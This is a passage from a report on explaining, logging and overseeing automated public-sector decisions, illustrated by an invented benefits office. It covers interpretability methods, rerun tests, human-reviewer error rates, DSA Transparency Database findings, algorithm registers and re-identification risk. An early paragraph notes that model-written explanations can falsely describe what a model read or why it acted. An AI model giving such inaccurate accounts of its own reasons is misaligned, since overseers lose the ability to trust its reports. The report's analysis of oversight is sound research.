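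Another new method translates the model's internal numbers into English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe the numbers at some point in the computation, and a second copy to reconstruct the numbers from the description. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that nobody knows what the numbers encode, so the researchers count a description as good if the reconstruction is accurate. This test is indirect, and *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the descriptions include false claims about the text the model has just read, at a rate that doesn't fall with more training. An overseer could catch such an error by checking the file, but has no similar way to catch a false claim about why the model chose to suspend someone.

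*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey from November, concludes that understanding of how models work still lags behind what they can do. An auditor with access to a model's internals might use these methods to decide what to investigate, but they are not yet reliable enough for a tribunal to accept a trace as the reason for a decision.

### What to keep in the log

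The office can't record the true reasons for a language model's decision, but it can record enough for someone else to test the stated ones. For each decision, the log could hold:

- the full instructions and the case file as it stood at the time
- every document or database record that the model consulted, and what each search returned
- the exact version of the model and its settings
- the answer, the rationale and any chain of thought, marked as text that the model wrote and not as established reasons
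- the results of any reruns with a fact changed

Sharma stored each of the agent's searches, their results and the rationale, and found the repeated mistake about similar examples by reading them. Recording the model version is just as important, because Young could not tell whether the hosted DeepSeek-R1 was the model Chen and colleagues tested. If a tribunal heard the claimant's case a year later, the office would need access to the old version, either through its contract with the supplier or by keeping a copy of a downloadable model.

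Rerunning a model can test its rationale without access to its internals. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) does this by asking a model to name an edit that would reverse its decision, then making the edit and running the model again. But the same file can produce different answers on different runs, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that even removing a comma can unexpectedly change the output. The office should therefore run each version of the file many times and include a version with harmless wording changes.

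Suppose the model's letter told the claimant that the payment had stopped because three documents were late. The office runs four versions of the file 100 times each, with these invented results:

| Version of the file | Runs that suspend the payment |
|---|---|
| Original | 80 |
| Same facts, slightly different wording | 77 |
| All three documents on time | 74 |
| Last review seven months ago instead of nine | 41 |

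With 100 runs of each version, a difference of up to about 11 could easily be due to chance, so the late documents had no clear effect. The office's delay in reviewing the claim had a large effect, but the letter to the claimant cited the late documents and didn't mention the delay.

Reruns are harder with a case file than with the formula. The date of the last review might appear on a form, in a letter and in a phone note, and the office would have to change all three, or the model would be reacting to a file that contradicts itself. Facts can also matter in combination, which is why Mayne and colleagues changed up to two at a time. A file with 40 relevant facts has 780 pairs, so testing every pair 100 times would take 78,000 runs. The office would probably have to test only the reasons in the letter and the facts that the claimant disputes.

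The first row of the table shows that the model would have let the claimant keep the payment in 20 of 100 runs on exactly the same file. Like disagreement between equally accurate models, this inconsistency is a good reason to have a caseworker read the file before the payment stops.

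## Do explanations help overseers catch wrong decisions?

A caseworker who reviews the file before a payment stops can prevent a mistake, but can also cause one by overturning a correct decision. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people distinguish a signal from noise. Here the signal is a wrong decision. A hit is a wrong decision that the reviewer overturns, a miss is one that the reviewer lets through, and a false alarm is a correct decision that the reviewer overturns.

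Suppose the benefits office suspends 10,000 payments and 200 of the suspensions are wrong. A reviewer checks all 10,000, catches 60% of the wrong suspensions and overturns 5% of the correct ones.

| | Suspension was wrong | Suspension was right |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer overturns it | 120 | 490 |
| Reviewer confirms it | 80 | 9,310 |

The reviewer corrects 120 errors but creates 490, so the office ends up with 570 wrong decisions instead of 200. The review could still be worthwhile if wrongly stopping a payment is more than about four times as harmful as wrongly continuing one, as it might be for someone with no savings.

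Langer and colleagues separate sensitivity, which is how well a reviewer can tell wrong decisions from right ones, from response bias, which is how readily the reviewer reports an error on the same evidence. The usual measure of sensitivity is:

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For this reviewer the result is 0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.9. The next table shows what would happen if the reviewer had the same sensitivity but overturned decisions less readily.

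| False alarm rate | Hit rate | Errors corrected | Errors created | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 120 | 490 | 570 |
| 1% | 33% | 67 | 98 | 231 |
| 0.5% | 25% | 50 | 49 | 199 |
| 0.1% | 12% | 23 | 10 | 187 |

Even the most cautious reviewer reduces the office's total errors by only 13. An explanation therefore has to raise reviewers' sensitivity to be of much use. If it only makes them more trusting or more suspicious, it just moves them from one row of this table to another.

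### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two forms of automation bias. People fail to act because the system gave no alert, or they follow its advice despite evidence against it. For example, police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

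People also reject advice they should have taken. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrule risk-score recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical could therefore lead them to reject good advice as well as bad.

Advice from a model can improve people's decisions on average without helping them recognise the advice they should reject. For an early experiment, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen built one risk model for loans and another from the records of 47,141 defendants released before trial, 29.8% of whom were rearrested or missed their court date. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then made predictions with the models' scores presented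 in various ways. Nearly every presentation made the predictions more accurate. But in none of them could participants judge their own accuracy or the model's, or adjust their reliance to the model's performance, and their responses to the scores were racially biased.

### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people seldom study each explanation and instead form a general impression of whether the AI is competent. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had few. Some worked alone. Others had advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong, and received it in one of five ways:

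- with an explanation, straight away
- with an explanation and, when the AI was unsure, its level of confidence
- only after choosing an answer, which they could then change
- after a 30-second wait
- only if they clicked a button to see it

As a group, the designs that made people choose first, wait or click reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing the explanation straight away, but did not eliminate it. The designs that worked best were also the ones people liked least. On average, the designs helped people who enjoy mental effort more than people who don't, so in an office they might mostly improve the work of caseworkers who enjoy it.

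A 30-second wait in each case would add about 83 hours to a review of 10,000 suspensions. Asking caseworkers to decide before they see the score would take more than 3,300 hours, assuming 20 minutes a file, because they would have to read every file properly.

### Explanations that people can check

The content of an explanation also matters. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) summarises three experiments. In 2021 Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. In 2023 some of the same researchers traced this effect to explanations that showed how much each input had contributed, and found that examples of similar cases improved decisions. In 2025 Kim and colleagues found that explanations from language models also increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but that people were better at telling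 them apart when they could check a source or notice an inconsistency.

An explanation that points to evidence in the file seems more likely to increase the share of wrong decisions that overseers catch than one that describes the model. A caseworker can check "The third document arrived on 4 March" against the date stamp, but has nothing to check in "+6 for months since last review", even if the arithmetic is correct.

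Overseers also have to read the explanation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) began as a study of how the presentation of explanations affects trust, and assumed that participants read every explanation in detail. The data showed that this assumption was wrong.

### Warning people about bias

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested an explanation that warns people about the model's bias instead of giving reasons for one decision. The researchers asked 48 non-experts in the United States, half of them African-American and half white, to decide whether to grant prisoners parole. Each person made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart showing how biased the AI was and against which racial group. The researchers simulated both the recommendations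 and the charts, and the recommendations were right exactly half the time.

| | Alone | With AI advice | With advice and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Average gap in accuracy between races | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Gap that an unbiased person would show by chance | 26.7 points | 19.2 points | 13.7 points |
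| Agreement with the AI | n/a | 58.9% | 56.6% |
| Usability, out of 100 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

Daish and colleagues report that decisions made with the charts were significantly fairer than unaided ones on most of their measures, and marginally fairer than those made with plain advice. The charts did not significantly reduce automation bias, which they measured as agreement with the AI, and the charts made the tool harder to use.

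The finding on fairness is weaker than it looks. The researchers measured the size of each person's gap, whichever race it favoured, and chance alone can produce large gaps when someone makes few decisions. The chance figures in the table assume a person who is right 60% of the time about both races. They fall from 26.7 to 13.7 points only because the person makes more decisions, and the observed gaps fall in much the same way. Daish and colleagues concluded from an earlier simulation that the different numbers of decisions would not affect the results, but this calculation suggests that they could account for most of the improvement. Repeating the study with equal numbers of decisions would show whether they do.

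### Real caseworkers

Most of these participants were members of the public who faced no consequences for a mistake. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with about 170 child protection workers in a Colorado county. Each weekday, teams of about five decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a randomly chosen set of families, they could see a score from 1 to 20 that estimated how likely each child was to be placed in foster care within two years. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months.

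Children from families in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower. If the score had no effect, chance would produce a difference that large slightly less than 5% of the time. The teams did not investigate more families overall, so they seem to have made better choices about which families to investigate.

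Workers did this knowing which kinds of data the model used, but not why a particular child's score was high or low. Explanations of individual scores were evidently not essential, though they might have helped further. The trial did not compare scores with and without them.

The teams also had the advantage of knowing the current allegation, which the model did not use. They heard it read out in full before anyone looked up the score. Another advantage was their training, which included cases where the score should not decide the matter, such as a clear allegation of sexual abuse about a child with no earlier record. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score drew the workers' attention to changes in a family's circumstances. The benefits were greatest in complicated cases.

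Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers with the score did better than the model would have done alone. They had to infer this, because leaving the decisions to the model was neither legal nor practical. The study is also part of a research programme co-led by the tool's main developer, although the researchers registered the trial in advance and measured harm with hospital records that the developers did not have.

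A benefits office could copy some of this. A caseworker might learn, for example, that the claimant was in hospital when the documents were due, which the formula doesn't take into account. Caseworkers who see only the three counts and the score have little basis for improving on the result, however well the office explains it.

### Does human oversight make bad systems acceptable?

Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made by software alone, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" involvement. He argues that most evidence suggests people cannot reliably do the checking these policies rely on. He also argues that relying on it makes it easier for agencies to adopt systems that should not be in use at all.

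One of Green's examples is *Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a commercial risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then it has to be good enough to justify those changes. The judge's discretion doesn't guarantee that the score meets either condition.

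Oversight can also shift the blame onto the overseers. After Detroit police arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match, the police chief blamed poor investigative work, although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have checked the match more carefully, but they had not chosen the system.

Green accepts that better interfaces might help but doubts that they can solve the problem. His reason is that agencies often adopt a model because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) calls this ironic, but also notes cases in which operators did catch errors. The Colorado trial suggests that the problem is less severe when staff have information the model lacks. The trial does not address Green's further objection that accurate review cannot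 justify a system whose purpose is unjust.

Green proposes instead that an agency be required, before deploying an algorithm, to explain in writing why it is appropriate and show by experiment that people can oversee it. The agency would run the experiments first with members of the public and then with its own staff. After that, the public or an elected body would approve or reject the proposal. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has similarly required city council approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

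Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a choice between checklists, which are simple but may not work, and tests with real people, which require far more resources. A benefits office may not need a trial as long as Colorado's. It could give caseworkers old files in which the suspension is known to have been correct or wrong, and compare how often they catch the wrong suspensions and how often they reject correct ones, with and without explanations. *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking, is a useful template. It varied whether the AI was right, how certain it was and what kind of explanation people saw, and it let participants do more research instead of accepting the AI's answer. Caseworkers need that option too, since many doubtful suspensions require phoning the claimant.

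### Which cases reach the reviewer

Reviewers also need enough time for each case. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists short viewing times among the obstacles to noticing a problem, along with badly designed screens, poor training and lapses in attention. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's grading of 82 student test answers in 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses.

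Choosing which cases to review can matter as much as explaining them. Suppose the benefits office reviewed only 1,000 of its 10,000 suspensions, chosen so that they included 120 of the 200 errors. The reviewer who catches 60% of errors and wrongly overturns 5% of correct decisions would correct 72 errors and create 44. The office would end up with 172 wrong decisions, compared with 570 when the same reviewer checked everything, and the review would take a tenth of the time. The selected cases may be harder to judge, which would reduce the gain.

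But the selection can easily go wrong. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to the UK Prime Minister into 21 policy topics. Yorke ran eight versions of the task that differed slightly in the instructions or the form of the answer. Each version matched the human coders' topics between 68% and 70% of the time. Yorke then referred labels for review if the model's probability score was below 0.99. The share referred ranged from 0.9% to 41.0% across the versions.

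| | Default version | Version that reasons before answering |
|---|---|---|
| Labels referred for review | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy of all labels | 69.6% | 68.5% |
| Accuracy of labels not referred | 83.6% | 68.7% |
| Share of errors that reviewers would see | About 65% | About 2% |

The last row is calculated from the others, counting any disagreement with the human coders as an error. Even perfect reviewers could correct only about 2% of the errors in the version that reasons first. Yorke warns that the software may have read that version's probability before the model reached its final answer, so the score may not reflect confidence in the label. An agency that made the same mistake could still truthfully say that people review every uncertain case.

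Referring cases on which several versions disagree would avoid this problem but miss errors that all the versions share. On each of 191 questions, all eight versions chose the same label and the human coders chose a different one. These were more than half of the default version's errors. The benefits office would therefore also need to check some cases that no rule selected. In the example above, the 9,000 suspensions that nobody reviewed contain 80 errors, so a random sample of 500 would include only four or five. The office would need a larger sample, or several months of samples, to estimate the error rate well.

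### What override rates can show

Green also wants agencies to monitor oversight after deployment, for instance by tracking how often officials overrule the software. He criticises guidance that treats frequent disagreement as a sign of meaningful review. The detection figures support him, because they show that rewarding high override rates can favour a worse reviewer. The reviewer who checked all 10,000 suspensions overturned 610 of them, or 6.1%. A much better reviewer, who caught 90% of the errors and wrongly overturned 1% of correct decisions, would overturn only 278, or 2.8%.

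Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, found that officials can substantially change a policy's results even if they are allowed to depart from only a limited number of recommendations. In their example, an employment service uses an algorithm to decide who gets training. Staff who know only each person's chance of finding work might favour the most employable, even though the policy was meant to encourage other groups to gain qualifications. These officials need an explanation of the policy's goals as well as of the score.

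Override rates are more informative when an agency breaks them down by official, by group of claimants and over time. Lumbroso cites a study of felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges used their discretion differently by race for defendants with the same risk score. Nobody had required the judges to record their reasons in a form that others could assess, and the pattern emerged only when researchers later analysed many cases together. Lumbroso wants officials to record every important choice along with the condition that would have changed it. For example, a caseworker might write, "I confirmed the suspension because the third document was late, and would have reversed it if the post room had received it by 1 March", and an auditor could check the date.

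To find out how many overrides were right, the office would have to examine the confirmed suspensions as well as the overturned ones. It could give a random sample of both to a second caseworker who sees neither the score nor the first caseworker's decision.

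## What have public decision logs and registers shown so far?

A second caseworker who rechecks a sample of suspensions needs the office's private files, and outsiders rarely get anything comparable. One very large exception is the Transparency Database of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Since September 2023, the DSA has required platforms to send the European Commission an entry for each decision to remove or restrict someone's content, and the Commission publishes the entries in the database.

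The database is useful evidence for governments because platforms and benefits offices both apply rules to huge numbers of cases, often with software, and both owe the affected person reasons. The comparison is imperfect because losing a post usually matters less than losing an income, and platforms mostly enforce rules they wrote themselves. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms and conditions. But benefits staff who had to publish an entry for every suspension would be just as tempted to fill in the form quickly and vaguely.

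### What goes into the database

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires a platform to give the user a statement of reasons, and Article 24(5) requires it to send a copy to the Transparency Database. Very large platforms, which have at least 45 million users in the EU, had to start complying in 2023. Other online platforms, except micro and small enterprises, had to start on 17 February 2024, according to the European Commission's *Digital Services Act Commission launches Transparency Database*.

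The European Commission's *API and Schema* lists the fields. The table's right-hand column shows what the invented benefits office might enter for the claimant on 53 points if it had to use a similar form.

| Field | Required? | Possible entry for the claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Type of restriction | Yes | Payment suspended |
| Legal or contractual ground, with an explanation | Yes | The section of the statute on suspensions |
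| Facts and circumstances, in up to 5,000 characters | Yes | "We found irregularities in your claim" |
| Category of violation | Yes | Other |
| What prompted the decision, such as a complaint | Yes | The office's own initiative |
| Whether software detected the case | Yes | Yes |
| Whether software decided it fully, partially or not at all | Yes | Fully |
| Date of the content and date of the restriction | Yes | Date of the claim and date the payment stopped |
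| Language of the content, and keywords that narrow the category | No | Blank |

This entry would be complete, but it would not mention the three counts, the score or the version of the formula. The office could put them in the free text, but the form has no separate field for them.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission publishes each entry the day after it arrives. People can search for the entry on the website for 180 days. After that, they can find it only in the daily download files, which are meant to stay online for 18 months under the Commission's *Data Retention Policy* (2024). A dashboard shows totals for the last five years. In practice the Commission has kept the files up longer, and in August 2026 it still offered those from the first day. Working with the files requires powerful computers, since the full set took up 4.1 terabytes by October 2024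 (European Commission, *dsa-tdb’s documentation*).

At the start of September 2026, the home page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* reported 3,804,771,378 entries from the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. The entries came from 367 platforms, which had marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

### The first hundred days

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed all 353 million entries that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days. These were less than a quarter of the total, because Google Shopping alone had submitted more than a billion. Figures for the whole database, such as the 43%, may therefore reflect product listings more than speech.

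The entries were often vague. None of the eight platforms stated the language of the content, which was an optional field. YouTube added a keyword to about 83% of its entries, but the keyword was always "other". The form had no option for actions against accounts rather than posts, so platforms filed those under "other" too, and each platform worded them differently.

Some of the entries were also hard to believe. X, formerly Twitter, reported that it had made every decision without any automation and on the same day the user posted the content. It described 99.8% of the content as synthetic media, such as AI-generated images. X sent the database only 466,400 entries in 100 days. But its own periodic transparency report, which the DSA also requires, listed about 2 million actions against accounts in 54 days, 74.3% of them automated.

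Meta's two accounts of Facebook also conflicted. In its transparency report, Meta said that software had automatically removed 46.68 million pieces of content, about 94% of all removals, but it marked none of its database entries as fully automated. Trujillo and his co-authors suggest that Meta may have counted the staff who check the software's accuracy as human involvement. They disagree with that reading, since nobody was involved in the removals themselves. A benefits office could likewise describe its suspensions as partly automated because someone audits the formula once a year.

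### Automation and territory

In *Trading nuance for scale*, Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) studied 439 million entries from the same platforms over the first four months. They found that 99.13% of the decisions applied across the whole EU or the slightly larger European Economic Area. A flawed rule or filter therefore usually affects users in every country, which nobody could learn from a single user's notice. Only TikTok, YouTube and X reported a noticeable number of decisions for particular countries.

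They also found that platforms acted faster when they detected content automatically. Content that people had detected was more likely to get a manual decision, which took longer and more often applied to a single country. For TikTok in France, the median delay was more than 30 days.

The form records when the user posted the content and when the restriction began, but not when the platform first noticed the problem, so it can't show whether human review takes a month. If nobody reported a post for 29 days and a moderator then removed it in one day, the log would show a 30-day delay. A benefits office would need to log both the date it flagged a claim and the date it stopped the payment for an auditor to tell how long caseworkers spent on the claim.

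Most of the entries in this study were also in the earlier one, so agreement between the two is not independent evidence. Both studies relied on what the platforms chose to report.

### Comparing the log with the platforms' own reports

In July 2025 the Commission changed the database's categories to match a new standard template for transparency reports. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, used the first reports in this format to check the database. They collected 630 million entries from the second half of 2025, again from the eight largest social media platforms. The two columns in the table should match, because both show how often each platform said it had enforced its own terms without anyone submitting a notice.

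| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
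| X | None | 20.87 million |

Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest reported fairly similar numbers of actions in their own documents and in the database. YouTube reported more than 170 times as many actions in its own document as in the database. The database shows no cases of X enforcing its own terms on its own initiative, although X says it did so almost 21 million times.

The comparison does not show which figure is right, or that anyone meant to mislead. The researchers think separate teams may prepare the two records and interpret the rules differently. X scored worst of the eight for its database entries but tied for the top score for its transparency report.

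Entries also arrived late, even though the DSA requires platforms to submit them without undue delay. TikTok sent nothing on 36 days and had a median delay of 17.6 days. X sent almost nothing for the first 56 days and had a median delay of 30.9 days. The Commission publishes entries the day after it receives them, but this helps little when a platform has already waited a month to submit them.

Several of these faults were already public. Facebook and Instagram still marked no decisions as fully automated, and X still reported same-day decisions with almost no automation. In *Automated Transparency* (2024), a study of 131 million early entries, Kaushal, Van De Kerkhof and colleagues had warned that platforms might use the database mainly to appear compliant. Publication made the faults easier to find, but it did not make the platforms fix them. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci want the Commission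 to define terms such as "partially automated" more precisely and to use software to check transparency reports before platforms publish them.

### What an entry cannot show

The database does not contain the posts, so a reader who learns that a platform removed a photo for nudity cannot judge whether the photo broke the rule. Platforms also have to remove personal data from an entry before submitting it. Papaevangelou and Votta cite a suggestion that entries could have linked to the content where possible. Researchers may be able to get the content through a separate legal procedure.

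The reasons do not help much either. In September 2026 the most common category was "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". The form allows several pages of explanation, but Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci excluded the longest text fields from their analysis because a sample suggested they would not help answer their questions. The largest studies have therefore mostly counted responses in the form's tick-box fields.

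Two omissions are easier to overlook. A platform files an entry only when it restricts something, so the database has no record of reported posts that the platform decided to leave up. Similarly, if the benefits office logged only suspensions, readers could not tell from the log that the formula was missing most of the overpayments. The form also has no field for the result of an appeal, so readers can't tell from an entry whether the platform later admitted a mistake and restored the post.

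### What appeals reveal

Users can appeal to the platform first. Since the DSA gave them this right, they have challenged 165 million decisions, and platforms have reversed 30% of them. Users can also go to an independent out-of-court body at little or no charge. The Commission says these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

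That figure depends heavily on how the bodies treat cases they could not examine, as Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) shows. The centre asks the platform for the disputed content and checks whether the platform's decision followed its own policies. If the content does not arrive within 30 days, the centre may rule for the user by default. Between April 2025 and March 2026, 7,378 of its 10,285 decisions were defaults.

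| Decisions by Appeals Centre Europe | Number | Share against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Removed content, reviewed | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Content left up, reviewed | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspended accounts, reviewed | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All reviewed decisions | 2,907 | 59% |
| All decisions, including defaults | 10,285 | 88% |

The last figure can be calculated from the centre's totals. Both 59% and 88% are accurate figures for how often the centre ruled against platforms. The Commission does not say whether its 52% includes defaults, and the 52% in the first row is a different statistic that happens to match.

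These percentages are not error rates for platforms' decisions in general, because most people never appeal and those who do think they have a good case. A benefits office that lost half its appeals might be right about nearly all its suspensions, or it might have wrongly suspended thousands of people who never appealed.

Even so, the appeals show more than the log about whether decisions were right, because someone looks at the content. They also show where a platform cannot or will not support its decision. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts, but it was given the material it needed to review fewer than 150 of them. Some platforms said they could not find the content, even when the user had supplied everything needed to identify it. A tribunal would be in a similar position if the benefits office could not produce the documents behind the claimant's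 score.

Winning an appeal does not guarantee a remedy, because the rulings are not binding. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports figures from User Rights, a German appeal body where two of them work. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded, and in 72.1% of those in which it carried out a substantive legal review. TikTok handled the content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of cases, but Meta's platforms did so in about 13%.

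Appeals Centre Europe has also collected related cases as evidence of a wider problem. Three organisations sent it more than 1,000 disputes about posts that platforms had left up, and it overturned 68% of the decisions it reviewed. Hughes (2026), the centre's chief executive, says in *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that the centre sent the case studies to the board of EU regulators, but that most of the offending posts were still online.

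### Who has used the log

Researchers seem to have benefited most so far. The database let them compare platforms on a scale that was previously impossible and find contradictions they would otherwise have missed. For example, X's transparency report would have looked like one of the best available without the database.

Cases in which the database led to enforcement are harder to find. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X during the first 100 days, partly over content moderation, and Papaevangelou and Votta think the inconsistent entries could serve as evidence. But the first fine under the DSA, 120 million euros against X, was for other breaches. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Years On* (2026) mentions the deceptive design of X's blue checkmark and a lack of transparency about advertising.

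The database is even less useful to the person whose post was removed. The notice they receive should already give the same reasons, and it must also explain how to appeal, which the database omits.

### Registers of systems

Public registers avoid many of these problems because they hold no individual decisions. The UK's version, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, covers tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public, according to a minister's reply in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). The UK government's *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* gives the example of a machine-learning model that scores people to help decide whether they are eligible for benefits.

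The register grew slowly until central government departments had to use it. It had 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). The OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* later counted 125. Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* has since collected 136 records from 73 public bodies.

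It's unclear how complete the UK's published records are. According to the OECD article, departments met a target to publish records for every relevant tool they had identified as of March 2025. The target excluded the public bodies attached to those departments, and it could not cover tools that a department had failed to identify. Elsewhere in the public sector, the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* only encourages organisations to take part and allows exemptions. A local council with no record may use no algorithms or may not have filed anything.

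The Dutch Algorithm Register, which opened in December 2022, has a similar weakness. Agencies had no general legal duty to file when it opened, and they can leave out systems used in areas such as criminal investigation and intelligence.

The EU's database of high-risk AI systems will have a firmer legal basis. Article 49 of the AI Act requires providers to register these systems and public authorities to register their use of them. However, systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section that the public cannot see. The high-risk rules have been postponed to December 2027, so it is too early to judge the database by its contents.

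Registers help people work out what to ask. An MP who knows a tool's name and purpose can request its error rate in a way that a department will find harder to evade. A journalist can notice that two agencies bought the same product. It is less certain whether ordinary people benefit. According to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, officials analysed the published records in March 2026 to find out how well they increase public understanding and trust. But analysing the records cannot show whether the public reads them, and a survey or an experiment would be a better test.

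Register entries are also hard to verify. Researchers noticed the gap in YouTube's figures because two records described the same actions. If the benefits office's entry said that a caseworker reviews every suspension, readers would have nothing to compare it with unless the office also released data on its decisions.

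## What does a published log reveal about the people in it?

A benefits office that published its decision log would presumably remove the names first. Readers might still re-identify some of the people in it, which means working out who an entry is about by linking it to facts from elsewhere. Suppose the invented office published these six entries:

| Entry | Town | Month | Address changes | Outcome |
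|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Millbrook | March | 0 | Payment continues |
| 2 | Millbrook | March | 0 | Payment stops |
| 3 | Millbrook | March | 1 | Payment continues |
| 4 | Millbrook | March | 2 | Payment stops |
| 5 | Hillford | March | 1 | Payment stops |
| 6 | Hillford | March | 2 | Payment continues |

Entry 4 is about the claimant on 53 points. A neighbour may know that the claimant lives in Millbrook, receives benefits and has moved twice. Entry 4 is the only Millbrook entry with two address changes, so the neighbour learns that the claimant's payment stopped. If the office had decided the claimant's case in April, entry 4 would be about someone else, and the neighbour would wrongly believe that the claimant had lost the payment.

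A few ordinary facts are often enough to identify someone. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney calculated that zip code, birth date and gender together identify 87% of people in the United States, a figure cited in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026). The columns an auditor would want, such as late documents and the date of the last review, would probably make most entries from a small town unique.

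### Hiding people in groups

A table has k-anonymity if nobody can narrow an entry down to fewer than k people, according to the definition that Evert (2025), in *Assessing deanonymisation risk in unstructured text*, gives. Someone who knows the town, month and number of address changes can narrow entry 4 down to one person, so k is 1. The office could raise it to 2 by replacing the towns with a region and grouping the address changes:

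| Region | Month | Address changes | Payments that continue | Payments that stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | March | 0 or 1 | 2 | 2 |
| North | March | 2 or more | 1 | 1 |

The neighbour now finds two people who could be the claimant, only one of whom lost the payment. But if both had lost it, the neighbour would know what happened to the claimant without knowing which of the two they were. Grouping also makes the log less useful, because an auditor could no longer see whether suspensions were unusually common in Millbrook, where the post room might be slow.

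The office also has to guess which facts outsiders know. It can make a rough guess for a few columns, but Evert points out that nobody can calculate k for free text, because any detail might match something a reader has seen elsewhere.

### Adding noise to totals

Differential privacy takes a different approach. The office adds random noise to its published results so that none of them depends much on any one person. The formal condition is that, for every possible result:

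probability of the result with the claimant's entry ≤ e^ε × probability of the same result without it

The same must hold with "with" and "without" swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller ε protects people better. If each person can change a count by at most 1, the office can meet the condition by publishing:

published count = true count + noise drawn from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε

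A Laplace distribution has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. Its scale is the average size of the error.

Suppose the office stopped 12 payments in Millbrook in March and chose an ε of 0.5. The scale is then 2, so the published count is off by 2 on average and within 6 of the truth 95% of the time. The office might publish 14. Suppose also that a neighbour already knew about the other 11 suspensions and thought there was a 50% chance that the claimant was the twelfth. Even then, the published count could make the neighbour at most 62% sure either way.

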